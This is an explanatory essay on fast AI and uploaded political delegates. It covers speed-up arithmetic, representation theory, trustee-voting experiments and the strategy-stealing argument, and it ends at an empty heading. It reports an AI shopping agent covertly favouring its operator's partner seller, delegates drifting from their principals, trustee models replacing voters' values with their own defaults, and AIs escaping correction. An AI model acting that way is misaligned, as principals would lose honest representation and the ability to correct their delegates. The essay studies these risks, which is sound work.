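# Fast AI and uploaded delegates as a way for humans to keep pace with digital politics

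## What problem are fast delegates meant to solve?

If digital minds come to conduct politics faster than humans can follow, people could lose their share of influence over decisions they have no time to take part in. Fast delegation is a proposal meant to prevent this. Each person would act through a delegate that thinks as fast as the minds it deals with. The delegate would be either an AI aligned with that person's intentions or a human mind copied into software.

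A slow version of the idea is already close to practical. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a digital proxy that knows its owner's political preferences, tracks every issue on the ballot and votes in real time. It starts from the premise that representative democracy exists because not everyone can be present for every decision. Fast delegates are meant to address that problem and also the possibility that the minds present will think a thousand times faster than the people who are absent.

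### Speed-up and subjective time

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes two kinds: AIs, which engineers build and which may have little in common with human psychology, and uploads, which begin as human minds and move into software. Other writers call uploads brain emulations, or "ems". No upload exists yet. Some philosophers use "digital mind" only for a system that might matter morally for its own sake, as *Why digital minds could be a big deal* does, but Sotala's definition doesn't require that.

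Digital minds need not think at human speed. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. They conclude that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. This inference is loose, because one humanlike thought may take a computer an enormous number of clock ticks, and developers often improve a model's judgement in ways that slow it down, such as making it larger or letting it deliberate for longer. The size of the speed-up is a guess, so it makes sense to treat it as a variable.

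Let the speed-up, s, be how many times faster a digital mind thinks than a human. The digital mind's subjective time, the time it experiences, is calendar time multiplied by s.

| | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective time in one calendar year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Calendar time for a subjective century | 1 year | 36.5 days | 3.65 days |
| Subjective time in one calendar week | 1.9 years | 19 years | 192 years |
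| Subjective time in eight hours of human sleep | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| Subjective time in a four-year electoral term | 400 years | 4,000 years | 40,000 years |

The middle column is a natural reference case because it matches the most detailed account of such a society, the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world run by uploads. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he gives their typical speed as 1,000 times the human one. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* describes hypothetical legal persons whose minds operate about ten million times faster than brains, so that a subjective century takes them about five minutes.

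Even at s = 1,000, human political routines stop making sense. A government that opens a proposal to public comment for 30 days gives its digital population 82 subjective years to consider it. Someone who checks in with a delegate once a week has 19 years of work to review. A delegate that has a question just after its principal falls asleep waits most of a year for them to wake up.

### The upheaval argument

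Bostrom and Shulman (2023) drew a political conclusion from this arithmetic in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. If wars, revolutions and expropriations (seizures of people's property) kept happening at historically typical intervals, but measured in digital minds' time, a human with a normal lifespan would have to survive an implausibly large number of them.

The paper makes this argument tentatively and without figures. To illustrate it, suppose society has one upheaval per subjective century, which is mild by the standards of most countries' history. At s = 1,000, an upheaval would arrive every 36.5 days, or ten times a year and 800 times in a life of 80 calendar years. If a person had a 99% chance of coming through each one with life and property intact, the chance of coming through all 800 would be about 1 in 3,100. For the person to have an even chance of never facing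 an upheaval, upheavals would have to be about 115,000 subjective years apart on average, compared with the 5,000 or so years of recorded human history.

The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 Econlib post, while arguing with Hanson about how safe humans would be among ems. Caplan gave each generation of ems only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity and calculated a risk of around 40% per calendar year. That figure requires roughly a hundred em generations a year, or 25-year generations at s = 2,500. At s = 1,000 there would be 40 generations a year and the annual risk would be 18%, or 87% over ten years, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact speed. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic in his reply. He said that the book had offered "a reasonable hope" rather than a guarantee, and that he could say little in it about what would come after the em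 era, which might last only a year or two.

In a separate assessment of the book, also on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that the danger depends on ems having human psychology. He thought such ems would form a separate identity and separate social networks within a few of their own generations, so the risk would probably rise with time. If the digital minds were psychologically robot-like, he expected humans to stay in charge.

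All these numbers rest on the assumption that politics scales with subjective time: a society whose members think a thousand times faster also fights, revolts and confiscates a thousand times as often. People who otherwise take digital minds seriously disagree about this. Armies need fuel and factories, which keep calendar time. A society might also think very fast and still make its large decisions rarely, in which case it would have few extra occasions for war. The historical record doesn't settle what sets the pace. Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The frequency of wars*, found wars increasingly frequent since 1870 and linked the trend to the growing number of sovereign states, which would make the number of actors matter more than how quickly any of them thinks. (Other scholars, counting only the larger wars between states, see no rise at all.)

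Digital societies might also be more stable than ours. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky 2021) notes that digital people need not age or die, and that whoever controls their virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state if, for instance, power changed hands. Succession crises would be rarer if rulers did not die. Karnofsky finds the prospect disturbing because the same technology could permanently protect human rights or keep a dictator in power.

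These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 800, but they do less to weaken the argument, which holds even if the number is much lower. If a thousandfold speed-up made politics only ten times faster, upheavals would still come every ten calendar years, and a person would live through eight of them.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections", not that everyone needs a delegate. They think advanced AI might help to supply these protections, for example through "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement would trust to enforce it. Delegates address a related problem. They would represent a person during upheavals and while others negotiate the protections meant to prevent them, but would not make upheavals rarer. If negotiating an ultra-stable settlement takes a subjective century, the talks will be over in about five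 weeks at s = 1,000.

### One fast mind or many minds

So far "fast" has meant that each mind thinks faster, which engineers call serial speed. A society of digital minds could also do a lot in a short time by running very many minds at once, each at a modest pace. This parallel capacity is easy to confuse with serial speed because the total output can look the same.

Serial speed gives a mind more time. Sotala's example is a mind with twice the serial power of a brain, which might live through two seconds for each of ours; even a 10% advantage adds up to more than an extra month of thought per year. Extra minds do not add time in this way, and a rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, says how much they do add. If n processors can share a fraction f of a job, while the rest has to happen in order, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

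1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

With f = 0.99 and 10,000 processors, the work gets done about 99 times faster, and nearly all the remaining time goes to the 1% that can't be divided. Much of politics can't be divided either. A party can't answer an offer it hasn't received, and voters can't judge a policy before it has had results. Human organisations have always faced this limit. Sotala observes that adding people lets them do some of their work faster in parallel, but doesn't speed up steps that must happen in sequence. A ministry with ten thousand staff can read ten thousand reports in a day, but its minister still has only one day to reach a decision about them.

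OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the best present-day illustration. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of AI agents solved it in September 2026, with on the order of 10,000 working concurrently, about 88 hours after the first agents started. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 100 agent-years, which is an upper estimate because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. A single mind at s = 10,000 would also live a subjective century in 88 hours, but no agent in the run had anything like a century of experience. Each worked for at most 88 calendar hours, and the agents learned what the others had found through 2.7 million messages.

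The same figures give a rough estimate of how fast each agent was thinking. OpenAI counted about 130 billion output tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Across 10,000 agents and 88 hours, that is about 40 tokens, or perhaps 30 words, per second for each agent. A person talking produces two or three words per second. Words per second is a crude measure of thought, and the estimate could be off several times over in either direction, but it suggests a serial speed-up closer to ten than a thousand. At that pace, people could still steer the agents. During the run, OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems, switched them to a further-trained version of the model, and had useful findings from one group passed to others. For a mind running at s = 10,000, a single eight-hour wait for a human decision would have lasted about nine subjective years.

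Large numbers of digital minds can disrupt politics even if each runs at ordinary speed. Shulman and Bostrom note that because software is so easy to copy, population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime, and they would affect a democracy's next election. A person facing a crowd of ordinary-speed agents mostly needs enough representation, but a person facing minds with a high s needs a delegate who can act alone for what amounts to decades between conversations with the principal.

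### Principals, delegates and mandates

Some of the terms economists and lawyers use when one party acts for another also apply here. The principal is the person the delegate acts for. The delegate is any AI or upload that acts politically for a principal, however much discretion it has; designs range from something like a messenger to something like a member of parliament. The mandate is what the principal has asked and authorised the delegate to do. For example, a principal might tell a delegate to vote on housing as it sees fit, to bargain over pension rules but never accept a cut, and to ask before agreeing to anything that affects religious freedom.

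The principal wrote a mandate like that with the politics of that day in mind. At s = 1,000, the mandate is 27 years old in the delegate's time after only ten days, and the delegate is applying it to parties and disputes that may not have existed when the principal wrote it.

So the delegate needs more than a list of instructions. It has to be trying to do what its principal wants, which for an AI is usually called intent alignment. An intent-aligned delegate can still misunderstand its principal or lose a negotiation to a cleverer opponent. It also doesn't have to be good; if the principal is greedy, the delegate will press greedy claims. Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineers will "eventually" be able to shape and inspect the motives of AIs well enough for a principal to have highly aligned agents. If everyone had one, and the delegates were evenly matched, people might keep their relative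 influence in a politics too fast for any of them to follow.

One doubt is whether fast delegates would stay faithful to their principals. A human ambassador who spends 19 years abroad without instructions tends to come home with different loyalties, or at least different ideas about what home needs. At s = 1,000, every delegate goes through the equivalent of those 19 years each week. A delegate who had good motives when appointed may not still have them a subjective century later, and the principal may have no practical way to tell.

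The other doubt is about agency, and it would remain even if every delegate were perfectly faithful. A person might wake to find that their delegate had spent eleven subjective months in talks overnight and agreed to a new constitution. Even if the person read it and approved of every clause, it is not obvious that they took any part in bringing it about.

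## What could act as a delegate, and what would it be told to do?

A principal might choose among four kinds of delegate: an AI assistant working from notes, an AI with no aims beyond its assigned tasks, an upload of the principal, or an upload of somebody the principal trusts. They differ mostly in how they know what the principal wants. With any of them, the principal also has to specify in the mandate whether the delegate should vote as the principal would or do what it thinks is best for the principal.

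### An AI assistant with notes

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website where AI agents debate questions on their users' behalf. It runs at ordinary speed, but a fast delegate could follow much the same steps:

1. The agent interviews the user, decides what is worth recording and writes it into a memory document, which it takes to every debate.
2. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges its notes good enough. The user can also send it to a particular debate, and then it interviews them about that topic first.
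3. In each debate the agent writes a short opinion in the user's name and ranks the draft statements that all the agents have proposed. It can add a draft of its own. The site combines the rankings to pick a winning statement.
4. Once a week the site emails the user one of the agent's recent actions. An AI model chooses the action that looks most likely to misrepresent the user. The user can rewrite or withdraw it, or correct the memory document, which changes how the agent behaves in every later debate.

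The check in the last step can miss errors. The scoring model compares each action with the agent's notes, so if the agent misunderstood the user in the interview, everything it does based on that misunderstanding will look faithful. A fast delegate would also have done years of work by the time each weekly email picked out one action.

A political delegate needs both notes on what a person thinks and a mandate that defines what it may do about those views. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes letting each citizen decide how much freedom their AI has and when to step in personally. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer with expertise the client lacks, rather than making a political copy of oneself.

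Lawyers owe their clients loyalty, but an AI assistant may also serve the interests of the company that runs it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopper who asks an AI agent to find an item for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 from a seller that has a deal with the agent's operator, and the shopper never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the legal duty of loyalty and could face penalties that have no effect on software. The political equivalent would be an assistant that is less critical of a bill because its operator likes it, which the person it represents would find harder to spot than a $25 overcharge.

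### A delegate with no aims of its own

Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo proposed a more restricted kind of AI, under what they call supervised delegation, in a 2022 chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Their "aligned delegate" tries to do only what its principal intends, within the tasks the principal has given it, and has no lasting goals outside those tasks.

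Such a delegate learns what the principal wants from instructions in ordinary language. It should read them as a competent colleague would, inferring what is left unsaid. Its developers would train it on a very wide range of instructions and penalise it for going beyond a task, even when the extra action was helpful. People would keep evaluating its behaviour once it was in use, and developers would use those evaluations to train later versions.

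Tallinn and Ngo accept that their delegate wouldn't do its principal an obvious favour unasked, or stop the principal from making a series of bad choices. They prefer this to an AI that serves a person's ideal preferences or true interests, because such an AI might decide it understood those interests better than the person did, and then hide information or disobey.

This proposal is compatible with the note-taking assistant, since it concerns the AI's motives rather than where it keeps its information. It fits fast politics less well. Its safety comes from bounded tasks and frequent human evaluation, and Tallinn and Ngo themselves observe that an AI that needn't wait for human decisions has an advantage over more closely supervised competitors. To keep the delegate busy at s = 1,000, the principal would have to set a task big enough to fill years, such as "protect my interests in the constitutional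 talks". The mandate would then give the delegate the kind of lasting, open-ended goal that the design is supposed to exclude. If the principal set small tasks, the delegate would sit idle for most of its subjective time while other delegates went on negotiating.

### Uploads of the principal or of someone else

Nobody has made an upload, so this is reasoning from the definition. An upload of the principal wouldn't need an interview, because it would start with the principal's memories and habits of judgement, including convictions the principal has never put into words. It would decide how to vote by consulting its own opinion. It would report back in conversation, and at first the principal would probably find its reasoning very easy to follow.

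The political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls representatives who work like this "gyroscopic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Political Representation*, they rely on their own thoughts and experience, and voters choose them because they already share the voters' commitments. Mansbridge also describes a "selection model", in which the principal puts more effort into choosing the right agent than into monitoring and punishing it afterwards. This works only if the agent has its own reasons to want what the principal wants. An upload of the principal looks ideal, since on the day of copying it has all of the principal's reasons.

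An upload and its principal have different interests, even if their values are identical, because the upload lives on a computer and the principal doesn't. If the assembly votes on taxing computer hardware to pay for hospitals, they stand to gain and lose different things. The upload's values may also change over a long subjective life.

The principal could instead appoint an upload of someone else, perhaps a sister or a trade union negotiator whose work they have followed for years. This upload would have to learn the principal's wishes by asking, much as an AI does, and would have political views of its own. It might make up for this by being better at politics than the principal. Both the upload and the person it came from would need to be willing.

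| | Speed | Knowledge of the principal | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant with notes | Depends on model and hardware; perhaps ten times human speed today | What the principal said in interviews, plus inference | Anyone can read and correct the notes; the model that interprets them is much harder to read |
| Aligned delegate | As above, but it stops when its task ends | What its tasks require | Its developers expect constant evaluation, but motives remain hard to verify |
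| Upload of the principal | Unknown | Nearly complete on the day of copying, then increasingly out of date | No notes to read; the principal knows its starting character from the inside |
| Upload of a trusted person | Unknown | What a friend or colleague knows | No notes to read; the principal knows the original's record |

An AI delegate is easier to inspect than an upload, but an upload knows more about the person it represents. This is partly because the AI works from a short document, which is easy to check because it leaves out most of the person.

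### Burke and the case for binding instructions

With instructed representation, a delegate acts as its principal would say or vote. With trustee representation, it acts on its own judgement of the principal's interests. (Political theorists call the first of these the "delegate model", which is confusing here, since an AI or an upload could work in either way.)

The classic defence of the trustee is Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (November 1774). Burke's colleague had told the city's voters that their instructions should bind their members of parliament. Burke replied that voters' wishes deserve great weight, but that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reason more than of will, and that it makes no sense to decide before the discussion, or for people to decide when they are three hundred miles from those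 hearing the arguments.

Burke also argued that parliament is the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a meeting of ambassadors for hostile interests. Fast delegates would be much closer to the ambassadors, because each would have one principal to look after. According to *Political Representation*, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld treats three questions as separate: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how far they respond to sanctions such as losing an election. A delegate could therefore use its own judgement, as Burke wanted, while serving one person instead of the whole nation.

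St. George Tucker, a Virginian jurist, took the opposite side in his 1803 edition of *Blackstone's Commentaries*. He thought that people understand their own interests better than any individual can on their behalf, and that a government whose people can choose their rulers but never direct them is an aristocracy, whatever it is called. He did not accept voters' power to remove a bad representative as a sufficient answer, because he thought it better to prevent an offence than to punish the offender.

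That answer gets stronger as representatives get faster, since a bad one can do far more between elections. But Tucker also wrote that a representative must speak the constituents' mind on every subject "where he is informed of it". The doctrine gives no guidance on other subjects, and a fast delegate would face a great many of them.

American legislators faced a mild version of this problem in 1789. *Debate in House of Representatives* records that a member from South Carolina moved to add a right of the people "to instruct their Representatives" to what became the First Amendment. Elbridge Gerry supported the motion as an additional check on bad government. Roger Sherman objected that if instructions decided everything, a member would only have to present them. James Madison asked what a member should do if he learned of a danger that the voters didn't know about. William Smith pointed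 out that members from nearby states would get their instructions sooner than members from distant ones, who might vote against instructions that were still on their way. The adopted amendment contains no right to instruct.

### Why a fast delegate has to guess

Smith's constituents were a few weeks away by road or ship. At s = 1,000, a principal who answers every message within five minutes is only three and a half subjective days away, but the principal also has to sleep and work. If they spend an hour a day answering questions, at five minutes each, the delegate gets twelve answers per calendar day, which is one every 83 subjective days, or four or five per subjective year. Members of the US House cast several hundred recorded votes a year, so a delegate with a similar workload would have to decide about 99% of its votes without asking.

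A good mandate would cover some of these votes in advance. For the rest, agents have "implied authority" under the law to do what they reasonably understand their task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier if the sender hasn't named one. This works because everyone knows roughly what the sender wants. It would work much less well once politics had moved on by subjective decades. Suppose a delegate's mandate is to defend religious freedom, and the assembly is now debating whether a church may make ten thousand voting copies of one believer. The principal has no view on this and may never have imagined the question.

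An obedient delegate still has to predict what its principal would say. It could predict their answer on hearing the question today, or their answer after following the debate for twenty years. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI "digital twins" of citizens, tests the first kind of prediction by examining whether the twins can recover people's preferences on proposals those people haven't evaluated. The second kind seems fairer to the principal, but the delegate has to decide what twenty years of argument would have taught them, which makes instructed representation hard to distinguish from trusteeship.

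Hanna Pitkin, who wrote the influential book *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought that representatives should act independently, so long as the people they represent can judge for themselves and don't object to what is done in their name. This is a sensible compromise at human speed, but if the delegate is fast, the principal may not object until long after a law has taken effect.

### The same outcome as taking part

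Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a more exact standard for what an AI must match to represent someone in a group decision. They argue against requiring it to match the person's behaviour, which would mean that in every situation it says each possible thing with the same probability as the person. They think this requirement is too strong, because much of what people say, such as their turns of phrase, has no effect on the decision, and also too weak, because even small errors can compound as the discussion goes on.

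They therefore compare results. Let ω be the group's final decision and g(ω) the list of what that decision is worth to each participant. The representative is equivalent to the person if

average g(ω) with the representative taking part = average g(ω) with the person taking part,

where the averages run over all the ways the discussion might go. Their measure of representativity is the largest gap between the two sides across a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes. If that set includes every possible way of valuing outcomes, the delegate has to produce each decision exactly as often as the person would. With a smaller set, it can bring about a different law, as long as the law is worth the same.

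Jarrett and colleagues tested this using records of 1,662 sessions in which small groups of people in the UK discussed a political question in writing. In each session, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, participants wrote critiques of it, and the mediator revised the draft. The researchers trained language models to replace particular participants in writing critiques, but not in the other steps. In sessions the models hadn't seen, critiques from the trained models led to final statements that scored about as well as the originals, while critiques from untrained models led to clearly worse ones. However, another AI model estimated the participants' scores, and nobody asked the participants whether they felt represented. The researchers say they built these representatives for simulations and don't advocate using them in place of accountable humans.

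The definition leaves out a lot as a target for fast delegates. When the researchers replaced only one participant's critique, the choice of model made less difference, probably because the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques. Someone the procedure ignores is therefore easy to "represent", because almost anything said in their name leads to the same result. Similarly, a voter's delegate in a large election could vote at random and rarely change the outcome. Replacing everyone at once is a more demanding test, but it shows little about how well the delegate served any one person.

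The definition also requires the delegate to match the principal's own level of skill. If the principal is a poor negotiator, a perfectly equivalent delegate is one too, and it may face delegates that negotiate better. The principal also couldn't have taken part in a debate running at s = 1,000, so there is no outcome of their own participation to match. The delegate would have to match an imagined, sped-up version of the principal, and only an upload could show what that version would do.

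### What happens when the model judges for you

Trustee representation avoids these puzzles about what the principal would have said, but it relies on the delegate's idea of what is good for the principal. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects votes. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on 15 proposals on behalf of each person. Ten proposals were on contested matters such as immigration and abortion, and five were on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Each proposal also appeared in a reversed wording, and the researchers recorded each model's default, the answer it gave when not representing a voter.

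In the instructed condition, the model simply predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version of the formula used scores for six successive five-year periods, u₀ to u₅:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

With α = 1, all thirty years count equally. With α = 0.5, the last five years count for 1/32 as much as the first five. The other version used one short-term and one long-term score:

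U = w × u(short) + (1 − w) × u(long),

where a low w favours the long term. (The paper writes α for this weight as well, although it runs in the opposite direction.) Whichever option had the higher U got the vote.

In the instructed condition, Claude predicted that Maria, a Republican among the fictional voters, would vote against universal healthcare. In the trustee condition, it scored "yes" at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. "Yes" wins if w, the weight on the short term, is below 0.5, so Maria's vote depends on how much weight somebody gives to the long-term scores.

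On the contested proposals, trustee votes weighted towards the long term moved towards the models' own defaults:

| Votes matching the model's default, contested proposals | Instructed | Trustee, long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% of voters to 92%. When the question was reversed, support for reducing immigration fell from about three in ten to one in eight, so the shift isn't just a tendency to agree with any proposal. Some individual results do look like that tendency, however. Acting as a trustee, Claude Haiku supported a universal state pension on behalf of every voter, but also supported leaving pensions to individuals on behalf of 72% of them.

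The shift mostly affected people who disagreed with the models to begin with. On contested proposals, Republicans' votes matched the default 19% of the time in the instructed condition and 62% in the trustee condition. Independents went from 78% to 81%, and Democrats from 92% to 86%. The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 percentage points to 24. An assembly of such trustees would disagree far less than the public it represented. Agreement with the default also rose more among people with lower incomes, from 54% to 76% for those earning under $50,000, compared with 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

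Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on the questions where experts agree. In the trustee condition, Republicans' votes on these questions matched expert opinion 87% of the time, up from 68%, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on almost all of these questions, so the experiment can't show whether trustees move towards the evidence or just towards the model's default. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and on average its trustee votes agreed slightly less with the experts.

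The scores leave out people's values, since the prompts asked how well off each person would be. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health, would vote against a universal pension on principle, but as her trustee it judged that she would be much better off with one. Both answers could be right, because people often knowingly vote against their material interests. A trustee that votes for those interests instead is overruling their values.

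These results are only suggestive. The voters were fictional, so nobody could check either kind of vote against a real person's wishes or welfare. The models are also old; GPT-4o dates from 2024. The larger model in each pair shifted more on contested proposals, which gives no reason to expect the effect to fade as models improve, though two pairs are not much evidence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models and found that the choice of model affects how much influence an agent has in a group, but its influence experiment didn't compare instructed agents with trustees.

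The principal of an AI delegate would therefore have to decide, topic by topic, whether it should obey them or use its own judgement. They might let it use its judgement on how to reduce pension costs, but require it to answer as it predicts they would on abortion. Uploads have defaults too, but an upload of the principal would start with the principal's, and someone who appoints their sister's upload has had years to learn hers.

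## Why might delegates preserve people's share of influence?

Even a delegate that understands its principal perfectly has to compete with other fast minds, some of which may serve no human at all. The main reason to think it could do so successfully is symmetry. If people have AIs as good as their rivals', any plan that works for a rival should work for them too, so each side should keep roughly its initial share of influence.

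### The symmetry argument

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* gives the argument mathematically. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules give each player a nonnegative share of a fixed prize, with the shares adding up to 1. The shares can also depend on some fact about the world, X, that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

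Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric game can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows the other side's policy and can copy it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied this to a world where humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. If each unit of resources counts as a player, then k = 100 and the proof goes like this:

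1. Divide the humans' resources into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's holding.
2. Have every group adopt the AI's policy. If the AI invests in chips with probability 0.7 and in shipping with probability 0.3, each group makes its own random choice with the same odds.
3. There are now 100 equal blocs following one policy, under rules that can't tell them apart. Each must therefore expect the same share, e.
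4. The shares add up to 1, so 100e = 1. The AI expects 1% and the humans expect 99%.

The 99 groups can copy the AI's policy without knowing whether it is good, because all 100 blocs then share its strengths and mistakes equally. The groups also don't need to coordinate with each other, which helps because large coalitions find it hard to keep secrets. Each group only needs to be as well organised internally as the AI is.

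The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can count on only half the prize, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games where such a coalition can't get more. Minorities get no guarantee. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which the prize goes to whoever picks the most popular action, and a majority that secretly agrees on a randomly chosen action takes nearly all of it. One person with one delegate is a very small minority, so the theorem protects humans as a bloc but doesn't stop some of them from colluding against others.

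Taylor also notes that real actions depend on circumstances. If the AI makes its money from a port, 99 groups without ports can't do the same. They would have to copy whatever way of thinking led the AI to buy the port. Taylor leaves open how anyone could work that out from its behaviour.

### Influence that people can use later

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends the argument about games to the real world. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that the holder can later use for whatever they choose.

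The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Christiano imagines the humans' AI using the same planning methods that a rival used to find its strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating it. The humans' AI should therefore come up with a strategy about as good as the rival's.

The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, the stock example of an unaligned goal, would first have to get rich. An aligned AI can make the same investments on people's behalf. Politics doesn't always work like this. Christiano gives the example of a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre might advance one set of values but have no equivalent for another. People might then need to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and he isn't sure that even this would be enough.

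In a later essay, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano describes what people could do in the meantime. In his example, Alice and Bob disagree about the future, and each would lose ground by pausing to think while the other kept competing. If they have aligned AIs, the AIs can make money, fight wars and keep them safe while Alice and Bob take as long as they need to work out what they want. Then they tell their AIs how to use what the AIs have won.

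Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* draws the same distinction with the example of a parent who hires a security guard to do work directed by the parent's values. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI is advanced enough, but their values could still compete if highly competitive AIs acted on them. He finds this picture alien and in many ways "messed up", but thinks there is something right at its core.

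### Why people need AIs as good as their rivals'

The symmetry disappears if the 99 groups can't carry out the AI's policy. Suppose the policy is to answer all offers within a minute, day and night, after working out how each one affects thousands of other negotiations. A committee of people couldn't follow that policy even if it had a copy of the instructions.

Any lasting difference in growth rates eventually wipes out a lead in starting resources. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of resources and doubles them every month because it finds and takes opportunities quickly, while humans start with 99% and double theirs every year. The AI would overtake them after about seven months. These growth rates are invented, and fast thinking can't speed up factory construction by the same factor, but with a smaller lasting difference the AI would still overtake humans, only later.

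Christiano expects change to become too fast for humans to compete practically on their own. In Filan (2021), an interview on the AI X-risk Research Podcast, he predicted that large changes that now take decades would later take a couple of years, then perhaps a couple of months. He said things would go well only if AI systems were looking out for human interests throughout that transition, which for those systems would involve a lot of time, or at least a lot of thinking.

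So the humans' side needs AIs that can plan and persuade as well as the rival's AIs, at a similar speed. A delegate running at s = 1,000 would not restore the symmetry if it were a much worse strategist than the rival's AI.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano listed eleven possible failures, which fall into a few kinds:

| Kind | Failure | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
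| Other aims replace people's own | Developers can build capable AIs but can't align them | The most important failure |
| | Later generations want different things | Much less worrying; they may be wiser |
| | Firms and bureaucracies pursue aims of their own | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| People are weak points | Humans need to stay alive | Solvable in principle, at a cost most people would hate |
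| | A rival can change what a delegate's principal wants | Isolation would help, but people may refuse it |
| | Some values spread by persuasion more easily than others | More important than physical fragility |
| Bargaining favours some values | A minority can threaten to destroy what the majority values | Could be serious; no strong view |
| | Some actors don't mind risking catastrophe | Probably minor |
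| | Actors with simple, explicit values coordinate more easily | Probably minor |
| Divided aims | People also care about things other than long-run influence | Probably small, but not certain |
| Hard to classify | Some influence might run through simulated civilisations | No obvious effect on the argument |

Failed alignment is worse for delegation than the table suggests, because it moves resources to the other side. If people hand all their resources to delegates and a tenth of the delegates are unaligned, the split goes from 99–1 to about 89–11, even if the original rival gains nothing.

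People may also be unable to take the resources back. In Filan's interview, Christiano says this is because there may be no comparably efficient alternative to delegating, and the AIs may by then control the machinery people would need to change course. He compares the likely result to the situation of a rich person who gives subordinates instructions, but nothing ever happens. The person still owns the money on paper but can't find out whom to hold accountable.

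### People who haven't decided what they want

Several of the eleven failures arise because it is hard for people to say what they want. It is easier to train an AI, or run a company, towards a measurable goal such as profit than towards a good life for customers. Actors with measurable goals could therefore get effective agents earlier. They could also cooperate more closely, since two AIs with explicit goals might agree on a precise compromise and pursue it as a single agent, while two people who are still making up their minds have no precise goals to combine.

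Christiano thinks people have adequate substitutes. They could divide the proceeds of a joint venture equally and argue later about how to use them, or hold a lottery for control of the whole. They could also let some members vote to block certain uses. All of these work better among people who trust one another to behave decently with whatever they get.

People could also lose influence by delaying. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano said he had pictured people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but conceded that this "might just not be realistic". At s = 1,000, delegates keeping their principals' options open for ten years would experience 10,000 years. His tentative best guess was that some people would take years or decades, and that fast agreements made beforehand would protect them from a huge competitive loss. The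 delegates would then have to negotiate their principals' right to deliberate slowly as well as a share of the resources.

Keeping influence doesn't ensure that people use it well. In the same comments, Wei Dai estimated that people would easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate properly. Dai worried that people would fall for bad ideas and then have their AIs lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and a further 10% from harder ones. Neither had data to settle the matter, but even on Christiano's figures, a perfect delegate would leave a large problem unsolved.

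### Threats and persuasion

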